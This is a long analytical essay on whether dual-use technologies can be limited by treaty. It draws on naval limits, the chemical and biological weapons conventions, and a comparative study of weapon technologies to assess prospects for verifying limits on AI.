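The reply is right that governments can agree on limits without a perfect line between civilian and military ships. The naval powers of the 1920s knew that liners could be converted for military use and quarrelled about it in public. They still capped cruisers, even though an armed liner could do part of a cruiser's work. Step 1 of the dual-use argument, that a numerical limit needs a military object to count, is therefore too strict if it requires an object with no civilian substitute.

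Yet no navy turned a liner into a battleship. A liner has the big hull, powerful engines and empty space that a carrier needs, but a battleship needs thick side armour and heavy turrets, with a hull designed around their weight. The fast British liners of 1927 could not mount even an 8-inch gun, while a capital ship of the time might have eight or more guns of 14 to 16 inches. Conversion produced carriers and armed merchant cruisers, but it could not produce capital ships, which the 1922 treaty was mainly about.

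For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe can reasonably rate ships as highly distinguishable for the whole period since 1869. The exceptions they mention are Q-ships, which were warships disguised as merchant craft to lure submarines, and the merchant aircraft carriers of the Second World War, which were tankers and grain ships that flew civilian flags while operating aircraft. Japan's converted liners are another exception. The rating still holds, but Japan's conversions were substantial, producing 140,000 tons of carriers, nearly three-quarters of it from liners and the rest from tenders.

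Carriers also became more important. In 1922 the negotiators called all existing carriers "experimental" and let their owners replace them at any age. Twenty years later, carriers decided the main battles of the Pacific war, while battleships mostly played a supporting part. Conversion had weakened only a minor part of the 1922 limits, but that part covered ships that mattered more than battleships by 1942. A treaty that limits the main weapon of its time may leave room for converting civilian ships into the weapon that replaces it.

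The naval record supports the reply only where conversion resembles rebuilding a ship. Rebuilding took months in a large shipyard, used up a ship that could have earned its owner a profit, and usually produced a worse warship than one built for the purpose. Because of these drawbacks, the negotiators could tolerate some conversion. A data centre may be able to switch from civilian to military use without any rebuilding, and if so, the naval record gives no reason to think a treaty could tolerate its conversion.

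## How the chemical weapons treaty handles ordinary chemicals

Waterworks use cylinders of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and a helicopter crew can drop the same cylinders on a town without modifying them. The diplomats who drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, therefore had a harder dual-use problem than the naval powers had. They defined a chemical weapon mainly by its owner's purpose and set up a separate system of lists, declarations and inspections to check what owners were doing.

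### A weapon unless it has a permitted purpose

The treaty's main definitions are in Article II, published by its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article II, every toxic chemical and every precursor (an ingredient for making a toxic chemical) is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Specialists call this rule the general-purpose criterion.

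Paragraph 2 defines a toxic chemical as one whose action on living processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. The definition therefore covers poisons that chemists have not yet discovered.

Paragraph 9 lists the permitted purposes, which include peaceful work in industry, farming, research and medicine, as well as protection against toxic chemicals. It also allows law enforcement, including riot control, and military purposes that are unrelated to chemical weapons and do not rely on poisoning as a method of warfare. An army may therefore keep toxic rocket fuel, and a defence laboratory may make a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks.

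As this allowance for armies shows, the drafters separated poisoning as a method of warfare from all other uses of toxic chemicals. They did not try to separate civilian chemicals from military ones, which would have been hopeless for something like rocket fuel.

Nobody can see an owner's intention, but an outsider can measure what the owner has, so much depends on the test of types and quantities. A few grams of sarin, a nerve agent, are consistent with testing masks, but 20 tonnes are not.

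The drafters used a physical test for munitions. A shell or spray tank is a chemical weapon, even when empty, if someone specifically designed it to cause harm by releasing toxic chemicals. Step 1 of the dual-use argument, that a limit needs a military object, describes this part of the treaty quite well, but not the rule on chemicals.

Article VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) gives each party the right to make, keep, trade and use toxic chemicals for permitted purposes. In return, each government must ensure that everyone on its territory keeps to those purposes. This duty applies to all toxic chemicals, but inspectors check only some of them.

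### Lists, thresholds and inspections

Inspectors cannot use the general-purpose criterion to decide which of the world's chemical plants to visit, so the Convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. A chemical that is not on the schedules is still unlawful as a weapon, because Article II uses them only to identify chemicals for verification.

OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a United Nations conference, explains how the lists differ. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, mostly weapons agents. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some legitimate uses that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 contains chemicals with legitimate uses that industry makes in largequantities. Inspectors may also visit plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based)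 chemicals. NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, notes that this category excludes pure hydrocarbons and explosives.

A plant's duties depend on how much of a chemical it handles in a year. A firm must declare Schedule 2 chemicals at a tenth of the quantity that opens it to inspection. The declaration thresholds come from UK government guidance (2025), the inspection thresholds from NACWC, and the numbers of inspections from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

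| Category | Example | Declare above | Open to inspection above | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost any production | Any declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2, most toxic entries | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | 49 for all of Schedule 2 |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton, an abandoned pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Included above |
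| Schedule 2, precursors | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Included above |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

Schedule 1 chemicals are also subject to a limit much like a naval tonnage limit. No country may hold more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. This low cap barely affects industry, which has almost no use for Schedule 1 chemicals such as sarin, just as it had almost no use for battleships. For chemicals that industry does need, the negotiators set no cap and relied on reporting and inspection.

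The 200 inspections of 2025 took place in 39 of the Convention's 193 member states. Nearly two-thirds were at plants making unlisted chemicals, which are inspected because equipment for making a pesticide may also be suitable for making a nerve agent. Between 1997 and August 2025, OPCW inspectors carried out 4,891 industry inspections, or about 170 a year. OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but Fernando Arias, then its director-general, warned in March 2026 that travel costs, security conditions and restrictions in several countries might keep it from completing the 2026 plan.

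Inspections include checking that a plant's declaration is accurate and that the plant's activities match what was declared, according to UK government guidance (2016). Inspectors do not search the country for undeclared plants.

The negotiators created the challenge inspection for suspected cheating elsewhere. Any party can demand one at short notice anywhere in another party's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop it. The OPCW reports that no country has ever asked for one. It practises them regularly, but nobody knows how a real one would go if a government were determined to hide something.

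### Thiodiglycol and chlorine

According to *List of Schedule 2 substances (CWC)*, thiodiglycol is a solvent in some inks and also a precursor of sulphur mustard, the blistering agent used in the First World War. OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses mustard to show how the lists relate to each other. Mustard is on Schedule 1, thiodiglycol is on Schedule 2, and a common industrial chemical used with thiodiglycol is on Schedule 3.

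Suppose an ink maker buys 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in a year. That is above both thresholds for a Schedule 2 precursor, so the firm must declare it and inspectors may visit. They find that the year's ink production accounts for 9 tonnes and that 1 tonne is still in the store:

12 − 9 − 1 = 2 tonnes unexplained

The missing 2 tonnes may have an innocent explanation, such as spillage or bad bookkeeping, but the firm has to give one. A buyer who wanted the chemical for mustard gas would have to falsify the ink records too. This lets inspectors check the firm's stock instead of trying to judge its intentions.

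Part VII of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* also requires each party to declare how much of each Schedule 2 chemical was made, used, imported and exported nationwide, with trade figures for each partner country. If one country reports selling 300 tonnes to another that reports buying only 250, the inspectorate can ask both about the difference. Parties may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to the few countries outside the treaty.

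A firm that uses less than a tonne of thiodiglycol a year does not have to declare it, though making mustard gas from it would still be illegal. The negotiators were mainly worried about armies, which held thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons. The thresholds offer less protection against a small group that wants only a small amount.

Chlorine is on none of the treaty's schedules, though some accounts put it on Schedule 3. The toxic chemicals that OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists there are phosgene, cyanogen chloride, hydrogen cyanide and chloropicrin. The rules for other plants cover organic chemicals, and chlorine is an element, so they do not apply to it. No company has to declare its chlorine to the OPCW.

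Listing chlorine would probably have achieved little. The world makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics, medicines and clean water. In a plant that makes 200,000 tonnes, an accounting error of 0.1 per cent is 200 tonnes, or about 50 loads for a military transport helicopter. The audit that works for an ink maker's 12 tonnes would not detect the loss of enough chlorine for many attacks.

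Chlorine counts as a chemical weapon only under the general-purpose criterion, and perhaps only after someone has used the gas. On 1 October 2016 a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita, in western Syria. OPCW investigators identified it as an industrial chlorine cylinder before OPCW published its findings on who was responsible in January 2026. Those findings reported that the attack had injured 35 people and affected dozens more. Dropping the gas on people made its owner's purpose clear, although the gas itself had not changed since it left the factory.

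### How companies kept their secrets

Chemical companies had good reason to worry about inspections. A visit could reveal which catalyst a firm uses, how hot it runs a reactor and who buys the product.

In 1984 the United States proposed a treaty that would let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. Governments and companies then had to work out what that would mean for their own sites. Britain held practice inspections at military bases, several countries ran trials at chemical plants, and officials met industry representatives in Canberra in 1989. The negotiators settled on a compromise called managed access, which lets a government protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons during a challenge inspection.

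Under managed access, the host may remove papers, cover equipment and switch off computers. It may have inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It may also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products, so that the results do not reveal a commercial recipe. A host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

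Article VI sets similar limits on routine inspections. The inspectorate must avoid "undue intrusion" into lawful chemical work and follow a separate annex on confidential information. The parties must also avoid hampering one another's economic development. In a speech reproduced as OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), its deputy director-general described the resulting bargain, in which governments disclose enough to show they comply and the organisation protects what they disclose.

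These protections helped to win the industry's support, but they also make some weapons harder to detect. A laboratory that looks only for scheduled chemicals will miss a new, unlisted nerve agent. The general-purpose criterion is most useful against weapons of this kind.

### What the treaty has achieved

The treaty's greatest success is the destruction of declared weapons. By August 2025 its members had destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons they had declared, and the OPCW had verified the destruction. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Fourteen countries also declared 97 plants that had made or filled chemical weapons. They destroyed 74 and converted the other 23 to peaceful use.

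Article V of the Convention also requires that a converted plant be no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant that handles no Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors still visit converted plants after ten years, and in late 2025 they went to one in Russia and another in Iraq.

These results depend on what governments chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified that all the declared chemicals had been destroyed, but in March 2017 the Syrian air force dropped sarin on the town of Ltamenah.

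The inspectors had known for years that the Syrian declaration was incomplete. They identified 26 problems with it from 2014 onwards, and only seven had been resolved by March 2026. The OPCW says the remaining 19 involve potentially large quantities of undeclared weapons and agents, and that more than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. Its inspectors could report the problems but had no power to make the government fix them. They gained much better access only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024.

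Even then, evidence kept disappearing. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons. Syrian officials told them that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a local scrapyard.

In June 2026 the new government amended the old declaration to add facilities, materials and munitions that Assad's government had left out, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights group. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that the treaty's members restored the voting rights they had taken from Syria in 2021. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

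By early 2026, an OPCW team set up to identify attackers in Syria had published findings on seven chemical attacks, attributing six to Syrian government forces and one to the Islamic State group. Four used chlorine, two used sarin and one used mustard. Routine industry inspections could have done little about the chlorine, and the sarin came from a programme that Syria had hidden.

Another weakness of the lists was that they omitted the Novichok nerve agents, which Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War. The agents were still unlisted in March 2018, when someone used one to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had certified that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile.

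The general-purpose criterion had made this use of a Novichok unlawful from the start. Members then agreed to add several families of these agents to Schedule 1, and OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* records that the changes took effect on 7 June 2020. Two months later the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a related nerve agent. OPCW tests showed that it closely resembled the newly listed chemicals but was not on the list.

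Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded from samples of his remains that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a South American frog toxin that laboratories can also make. Chemists once studied it as a painkiller but gave up because the safe dose was too close to a lethal one. When the five governments wrote to Arias, he replied that Article II covers any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people, however it is produced. The chemical does not have to be listed on one of the treaty's schedules.

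The treaty has another gap for tear gas. Police may use it under the law-enforcement exception, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The OPCW has confirmed CS, a type of tear gas, in samples that Ukrainian investigators collected along the front line. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) explains that governments must declare which riot control agents they hold but need not accept routine inspections of them. The organisation therefore cannot check that a government keeps these agents for the police. IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025) relays a Dutch intelligence finding that Russia has also used chloropicrin in Ukraine. Chloropicrin is on Schedule 3, but farmers also use it to fumigate soil.

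Most of these violations involved chemicals that inspectors were not counting. This is some evidence that inspections help, but it may exaggerate their effect, because chlorine and tear gas are also cheap, easy to obtain and easier to explain away than sarin. It is also impossible to count the governments that might have diverted thiodiglycol but decided not to because inspectors might come.

### What AI changes for the inspectors

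In March 2026 a working group of the inspectorate's scientific advisers published OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines how AI could help weapons makers and inspectors. The group's 15 members came from universities, the chemical and technology industries and the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board.

The main danger the group describes is that AI may reduce the time and skill needed to make a toxic chemical. Some AI programs work backwards from a molecule that a chemist wants to a way of making it. Others predict how toxic a new molecule will be. Laboratories are also becoming more automated, and some let customers run experiments remotely. The group warns that these developments could change the traditional signs of a weapons programme, because an organiser may no longer need to gather experienced chemists in one place.

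The report advises the OPCW to use AI to look for new ways of making known weapons agents, especially from chemicals that no schedule lists. If such routes exist, a government could make a listed agent without buying the ingredients that inspectors track. AI might also help someone design a new agent. It would be a weapon under Article II as soon as its maker meant it for killing, but no factory would have to declare it. Adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1 took more than two years after the Salisbury attack, and AI can suggest molecules much faster than that.

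However, AI could make routine checks more thorough. Member states send declarations in several languages, and computers cannot search many of the older ones. The group recommends a system that would translate and digitise the declarations and extract the figures, with experts approving each record. Software could then look for inconsistencies, such as the mismatch between one country's exports of thiodiglycol and another's imports. AI could also help inspectors interpret chemical samples and use satellite images to prepare for visits.

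The group also proposes a list of warning signs of misuse, including unusual patterns of questions to programs that plan chemical synthesis, and the purchase or production of toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". That phrase applies the general-purpose criterion to a customer's behaviour. A question about a pesticide would look quite different coming from a farm supplier than from an anonymous user who has also asked about nerve agents.

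The group gives no estimate of how much AI has reduced the skill a weapons programme needs, so its warnings are expert judgements about a trend. They suggest that AI would help inspectors most with chemicals that countries already declare, while its main danger would come from chemicals and production routes outside the schedules. If AI makes the schedules less complete, the treaty will have to rely more on its general rule.

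### The same kind of rule without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has relied from the beginning on a rule worded much like the chemical treaty's test. It bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification. A laboratory may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine, for example, but not enough to fill bombs.

The biological treaty has no schedules, compulsory declarations or inspectorate. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself.

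The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly violated it. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to develop vaccines and medicines for civilian use. Thousands of its scientists and technicians were in fact working on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. If step 3 of the dual-use argument is right, we should expect this kind of evasion under civilian cover.

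In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspectors could check. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

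The rule was always clear. Nobody could have justified an anthrax weapons plant as a peaceful project, and the Soviet government never tried to, but lied about the facts instead. Governments can use a purpose rule to judge evidence, but in this case they didn't have enough evidence for almost twenty years.

Inspectors explain only part of the difference between the chemical and biological weapons treaties. Biological weapons are harder to inspect. A few grams of bacteria can quickly grow into a large supply, which makes the test of quantities much weaker, and a crew can clean out a fermenter before inspectors arrive. The chemical treaty also came into force after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. Even with inspectors, the treaty did not stop Syria from deceiving the other members.

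Even so, inspectors found problems with Syria's declaration within about a year of its joining the chemical treaty, and kept a public record of them for the next decade. The suspicions about Sverdlovsk, which fell under the biological treaty, produced no comparable record. Negotiators tried to add inspections to the biological treaty in the 1990s, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would fail to catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

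The chemical treaty shows that step 3 offers too few choices. Its members put all toxic chemicals under one legal rule without capping most of them, and set stricter requirements for the more dangerous ones. A maker of nerve agents must accept close supervision, an ink factory fills in forms and may be inspected, and a waterworks is barely affected. This approach works best for chemicals that a country needs by the tonne and that leave traces in factories and trade records. AI may not share these features. The approach works badly for chlorine, because an attack needs only a tiny amount compared with ordinary use.

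## What a comparison of 24 weapon technologies shows

The naval powers policed their limits without inspectors, while members of the chemical weapons treaty have to let inspectors into their factories. Two treaties are too few to show how much of that difference comes from the weapons themselves. To look for a wider pattern, Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 weapon technologies, from artillery to cyber weapons, and studied what happened when governments tried to limit them.

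### Catching cheats and keeping secrets

Vaynman and Volpe treat arms control as a trade-off. Each government wants enough information to catch the others cheating, but does not want to reveal secrets that would help them in a war. Some agreements fail because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose too many secrets.

The harder it is to tell military from civilian uses of a technology, the more closely the parties have to inspect it. A photograph of a shipyard may be enough to identify a battleship, but one of a uranium enrichment plant can't reveal a bomb programme, because the same plant can supply both power stations and weapons. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and most modern reactors need 3 to 5 per cent. A plant that has reached that level can keep enriching the uranium until it is fit for a bomb,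 so inspectors have to go inside and measure the enrichment.

Integration determines what else the inspector learns. Nuclear technology has few uses, and governments usually keep it apart from other industries. West German officials considering nuclear inspections in 1967 worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear know-how, but raised no fears about the rest of German industry or the army. An inspector in a shipyard could learn much more, since the yard might also be building submarines or a new kind of merchant ship.

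Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments guard military secrets most closely and commercial secrets next. They therefore expect arms control to fare worst for technologies that are in use everywhere and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

### How they rated each technology

The study covers weapons that states have used since the industrial revolution, and the vehicles and craft that carry them. Vaynman and Volpe checked their list for gaps against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The ratings of firearms, biotechnology, long-range rockets, space technology and drones changed over time, so they split each of these five technologies into two periods, which gave them 29 cases.

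They rated each technology high or low for distinguishability, for integration into the armed forces and for integration into the civilian economy. They based the two integration ratings on how many purposes the technology serves and how cheap it is to use.

The US Forest Service fires old army howitzers at mountainsides to set off avalanches before they can bury a road. Observers can't tell such a gun's purpose from its physical features, but a single gun on a fixed mount with a small stock of shells looks nothing like an artillery regiment. Vaynman and Volpe therefore rate artillery as highly distinguishable. Even when the hardware is identical, observers can tell military from civilian use if the amount and location of the hardware make its purpose clear.

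Pickup trucks get a low rating. A militia can bolt a machine gun to the back of a Toyota, fight with it, then remove the gun and drive off in ordinary traffic.

### The results

The table gives the four combinations. Its last column leaves out limits on airships, railway guns and torpedoes, because the victors of a war imposed those limits on a defeated country.

| Distinguishability | Integration | Prediction | Cases | Cases with a negotiated limit |
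|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles to agreement | 2 | 2 |
| High | High | Agreements that avoid or restrict inspections | 16 | 13 |
| Low | Low | Narrow agreements, probably with close inspection | 6 | 3 |
| Low | High | Almost no agreements | 5 | 1 |

The two easiest cases are long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before it. The group of 16 contains most conventional weapons, including ships, aircraft, armoured vehicles and explosives. Governments that limited these weapons either used no inspectors or limited their access. The Korean armistice of 1953, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at named ports of entry. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed very intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period.

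Governments reached agreements on three of the six technologies with two low ratings: chemicals, nuclear technology and early biotechnology. They reached none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound.

Vaynman and Volpe call the remaining combination a "dead zone". It includes cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement in this group is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors and which the Soviet Union secretly broke.

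Distinguishability made a large difference to whether governments negotiated limits, which is the more important result for AI. Governments negotiated limits in 15 of the 18 cases that were easy to distinguish (83 per cent), but in only four of the 11 that were hard to distinguish (36 per cent). Widespread use by itself made almost no difference, since they negotiated limits in 14 of the 21 highly integrated cases (67 per cent) and in five of the eight others (63 per cent). These counts consider one rating at a time, the numbers are small, and the cases differ in many other ways.

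Ships illustrate this best. Vaynman and Volpe rate them as highly integrated in both civilian and military life. Civilians used ships to carry freight and passengers, catch fish and hunt whales, while navies used them for tasks ranging from blockades to coastal defence. The naval powers limited warships anyway, because guns and armour set them apart from merchant vessels. Governments could therefore do without inspectors, which protected the other secrets of their shipyards but left undetected some hidden tonnage that inspectors might have found.

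Chemicals were almost the opposite. The nerve agent sarin and ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, are both colourless, odourless liquids, so inspectors have to take samples to tell them apart. But armies kept chemical weapons in special units with a narrow role, so inspectors could examine them closely without learning much about the rest of the army. Chemical companies were already used to government inspectors at home, and by the 1990s the industry was mature enough to have relatively few secrets that would help a competitor.

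The record of these weapons suggests that the number of uses AI has, which people usually stress, would not rule out a treaty if outsiders could tell the military uses from the civilian ones.

### Rockets before and after 1970

Long-range rockets and space technology both changed category around 1970, which allows a better test because the main governments involved stayed the same.

Early long-range rockets were hard to classify as civilian or military. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified intercontinental missile, and the United States later put astronauts into orbit on modified Atlas missiles. Each country tested its missiles and space rockets at the same sites. By 1962 American intelligence had identified the main Soviet launch facilities, but analysts reported that the space and missile programmes shared them.

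In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on American and Soviet missiles. Each country could have built as many space rockets as it liked, provided it declared the factories, announced every launch, let observers examine the rocket beforehand and said what each rocket was for. The last requirement was meant to stop either country from stockpiling space rockets and later turning them into missiles. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections and the talks failed.

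The two kinds of rocket then became less alike. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers put them in hardened silos or on special trucks and increasingly used solid fuel. Space rockets became larger, mostly kept their liquid fuel and stood on open launch pads during days of preparation. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections. The SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 limited long-range missiles, and each side checked the other's compliance using only its own intelligence.

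Vaynman and Volpe argue that better spy satellites do not explain this change, since American intelligence had already found the launch sites in 1962 without solving the problem. It is harder to dismiss the explanation that the Soviet Union was behind in missiles in 1964 and expected to catch up, so it had reason to refuse a freeze whatever the rockets looked like. American officials also privately doubted their own proposal, because inspectors might learn about American warheads. Yet the study rates early rockets low for integration, which should have made inspection tolerable.

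The superpowers separated their missiles from their space rockets for military reasons, and other countries may combine them again. Iran and China have both launched satellites from mobile launchers, and in 2022 Iran tested a solid-fuelled rocket for launching satellites.

### Satellites and the failed talks

Space technology changed in the other direction. Early satellites did few jobs, and observers could tell what many of them were for from their orbits and radio signals. Spy satellites often flew over the poles so that the Earth's rotation brought new territory beneath them on each pass. In 1969 an American analyst found that anyone who knew the signs could usually identify a Soviet spacecraft's type from public information.

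Two years earlier, the superpowers had signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit and has no inspections. American officials trusted their own intelligence to detect a serious violation. They also saw little reason for anyone to cheat, because missiles were a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a warhead.

Later spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, so a craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation and targeting, and companies used them for shipping and surveys. Military uses of space technology had become hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology was highly integrated into both military and commercial activity.

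The superpowers discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89 without reaching agreement. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that no one could verify a comprehensive ban, and that the necessary inspections might expose military secrets and harm civilian uses of space.

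Bad relations between the superpowers do not fully explain these failures. The first talks stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments signed SALT II in June of that year. In 1987 they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles while still deadlocked over satellites. These comparisons are the best evidence in the study because the governments and the period are the same and only the technology differs. They are not conclusive, because the United States successfully tested its own anti-satellite weapon in 1985, and a government that wants to keep a weapon has a strong incentive to call a ban unverifiable.

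### How far the results depend on the ratings

Vaynman and Volpe proposed the theory, assigned the ratings and judged whether each case supported it. They weighed each technology's features individually, without a formula, and a scale with only two levels hides a good deal of variation among the technologies.

The entry on ships, for example, gives three reasons for a high rating but does not discuss speed of conversion, although that is one of the four features in the paper's method. It also omits the 140,000 tons of aircraft carriers that Japan produced by conversion. On a three-level scale, the battleships of 1922 might have been at the top and the carriers of 1942 in the middle. The entry does note in passing that China has recently used civilian ships for military purposes, which may mean the old separation is weakening.

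The treatment of chemicals and modern biotechnology is a more serious problem. Vaynman and Volpe rate the two the same way: military uses are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology is little integrated in the armed forces but highly integrated in the economy. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals in the group where they expect some agreements. Their reason is that chemical companies came to accept inspections, while biotechnology companies strongly opposed them. That explanation may well be true, but it sorts the two cases partly by how the negotiations went, which the theory is supposed to predict.

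In the study, governments reached agreements in one of the five dead-zone cases (20 per cent) and in three of the six other cases that were hard to distinguish (50 per cent). If chemicals were classified in the dead zone, as biotechnology is, the figures would be two of six (33 per cent) and two of five (40 per cent), and most of the difference would disappear.

Motor vehicles are also a doubtful example of the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count the lack of a treaty limiting them as strong support for the theory, but describe no attempt to negotiate one. They treat the lack of a treaty as neutral evidence for early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, where governments had other reasons not to want limits.

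The ratings also depend on whether the researchers rated an ingredient or a finished weapon. The same explosive can break rock in a quarry or fill a landmine, but explosives get a high rating for distinguishability because a mine or grenade is obviously a weapon. A chemical shell is obviously a weapon too, yet chemicals get a low rating because the military substances and factories look like civilian ones. Anyone rating AI would have to make the same choice, since an armed drone might get a high rating and the model inside it a low one.

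These objections weaken the claims about integration more than those about distinguishability. Moving chemicals into the dead zone does not change how many hard-to-distinguish technologies governments have limited, and leaving out motor vehicles only changes that figure from four of 11 to four of 10.

### Agreements without oversight

Governments often sign agreements that nobody checks. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (2026), Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight, using a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University. The strictest agreements give an independent body the right to check what states report. Others rely on states to report on themselves, or only let them raise concerns with one another. About 50 of the agreements, or nearly 40 per cent, have no oversight.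 The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so it is best read as a quick classification.

Wan and colleagues call the missing oversight a fragile political choice. The comparison of weapon technologies suggests a more favourable reading of some of these agreements. If outsiders can easily see a weapon, leaving out inspectors protects secrets with little loss. The count does not separate visible weapons from hidden ones, so it cannot show how many agreements fit this description. The naval treaty of 1922 would probably belong a level higher, since it required each navy to report its new capital ships.

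Technology explains the change over time less well. Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although missiles and chemicals had not suddenly become harder to inspect. Wan and colleagues attribute the boom to political conditions in which rivals had some trust in each other and a great deal to lose from undetected cheating. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 with no successor, even though its main subject, long-range missiles, is in the easiest of the four groups.

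Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology makes agreement easier or harder when everything else is equal. A low rating therefore does not prove that a treaty is impossible, and New START failed despite a high rating.

### The forecast for AI

Vaynman and Volpe forecast much less cautiously that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. They expect any sign that a system is military to be buried in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. AI is also likely to spread through the armed forces and the economy, and governments would fear that even limited inspections could expose other weapons and products. This would put AI in the dead zone with cyber weapons.

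They advise governments to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. States would agree on what they may do with AI and watch for the effects, without inspecting anyone's code. Space offers a modest precedent. The SALT agreements forbade each side from interfering with the other's means of verification, which many people took to rule out attacks on spy satellites. That rule survived even though the superpowers never agreed to ban anti-satellite weapons.

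Vaynman and Volpe concede that under such a rule, other states can respond only after the damage is done. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had this weakness because it banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but not their possession. Italy, which had joined the protocol, used mustard gas in Ethiopia a decade later.

The effects of AI may also be hard to recognise, since a building hit by a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. A rule on use would do little to reassure a government that fears the creation of a dangerous system. The draft treaty on artificial superintelligence limits training so that states can act before such a system exists.

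The forecast also has less evidence behind it than the rest of the study, because it applies lessons from complete weapons to a technology that was not among the 29 cases Vaynman and Volpe rated. They could hardly have included AI under their own rules, which excluded technologies that only enable or improve weapons, such as electricity, since they describe AI as an enabling technology.

Vaynman and Volpe also left out components and means of production, including semiconductors and high-performance computers. A table in their appendix rates 12 of the excluded technologies, and ten of them, including those two, are hard to distinguish and highly integrated. Adding these ten to the dead zone would have made the theory look stronger, because Vaynman and Volpe know of no treaty that limits them. They decided against it because governments had little reason to want such limits. That was fair,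 but it means the study offers almost no evidence on whether governments could limit computing hardware if they wanted to.

The claim that no agreement covers these technologies is also overstated. Elsewhere, Vaynman and Volpe treat groups that coordinate export controls as a form of arms control. One such group, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 member states, and its control lists include some advanced computers and chipmaking equipment. These controls restrict sales to other countries but do not cap what a member may own.

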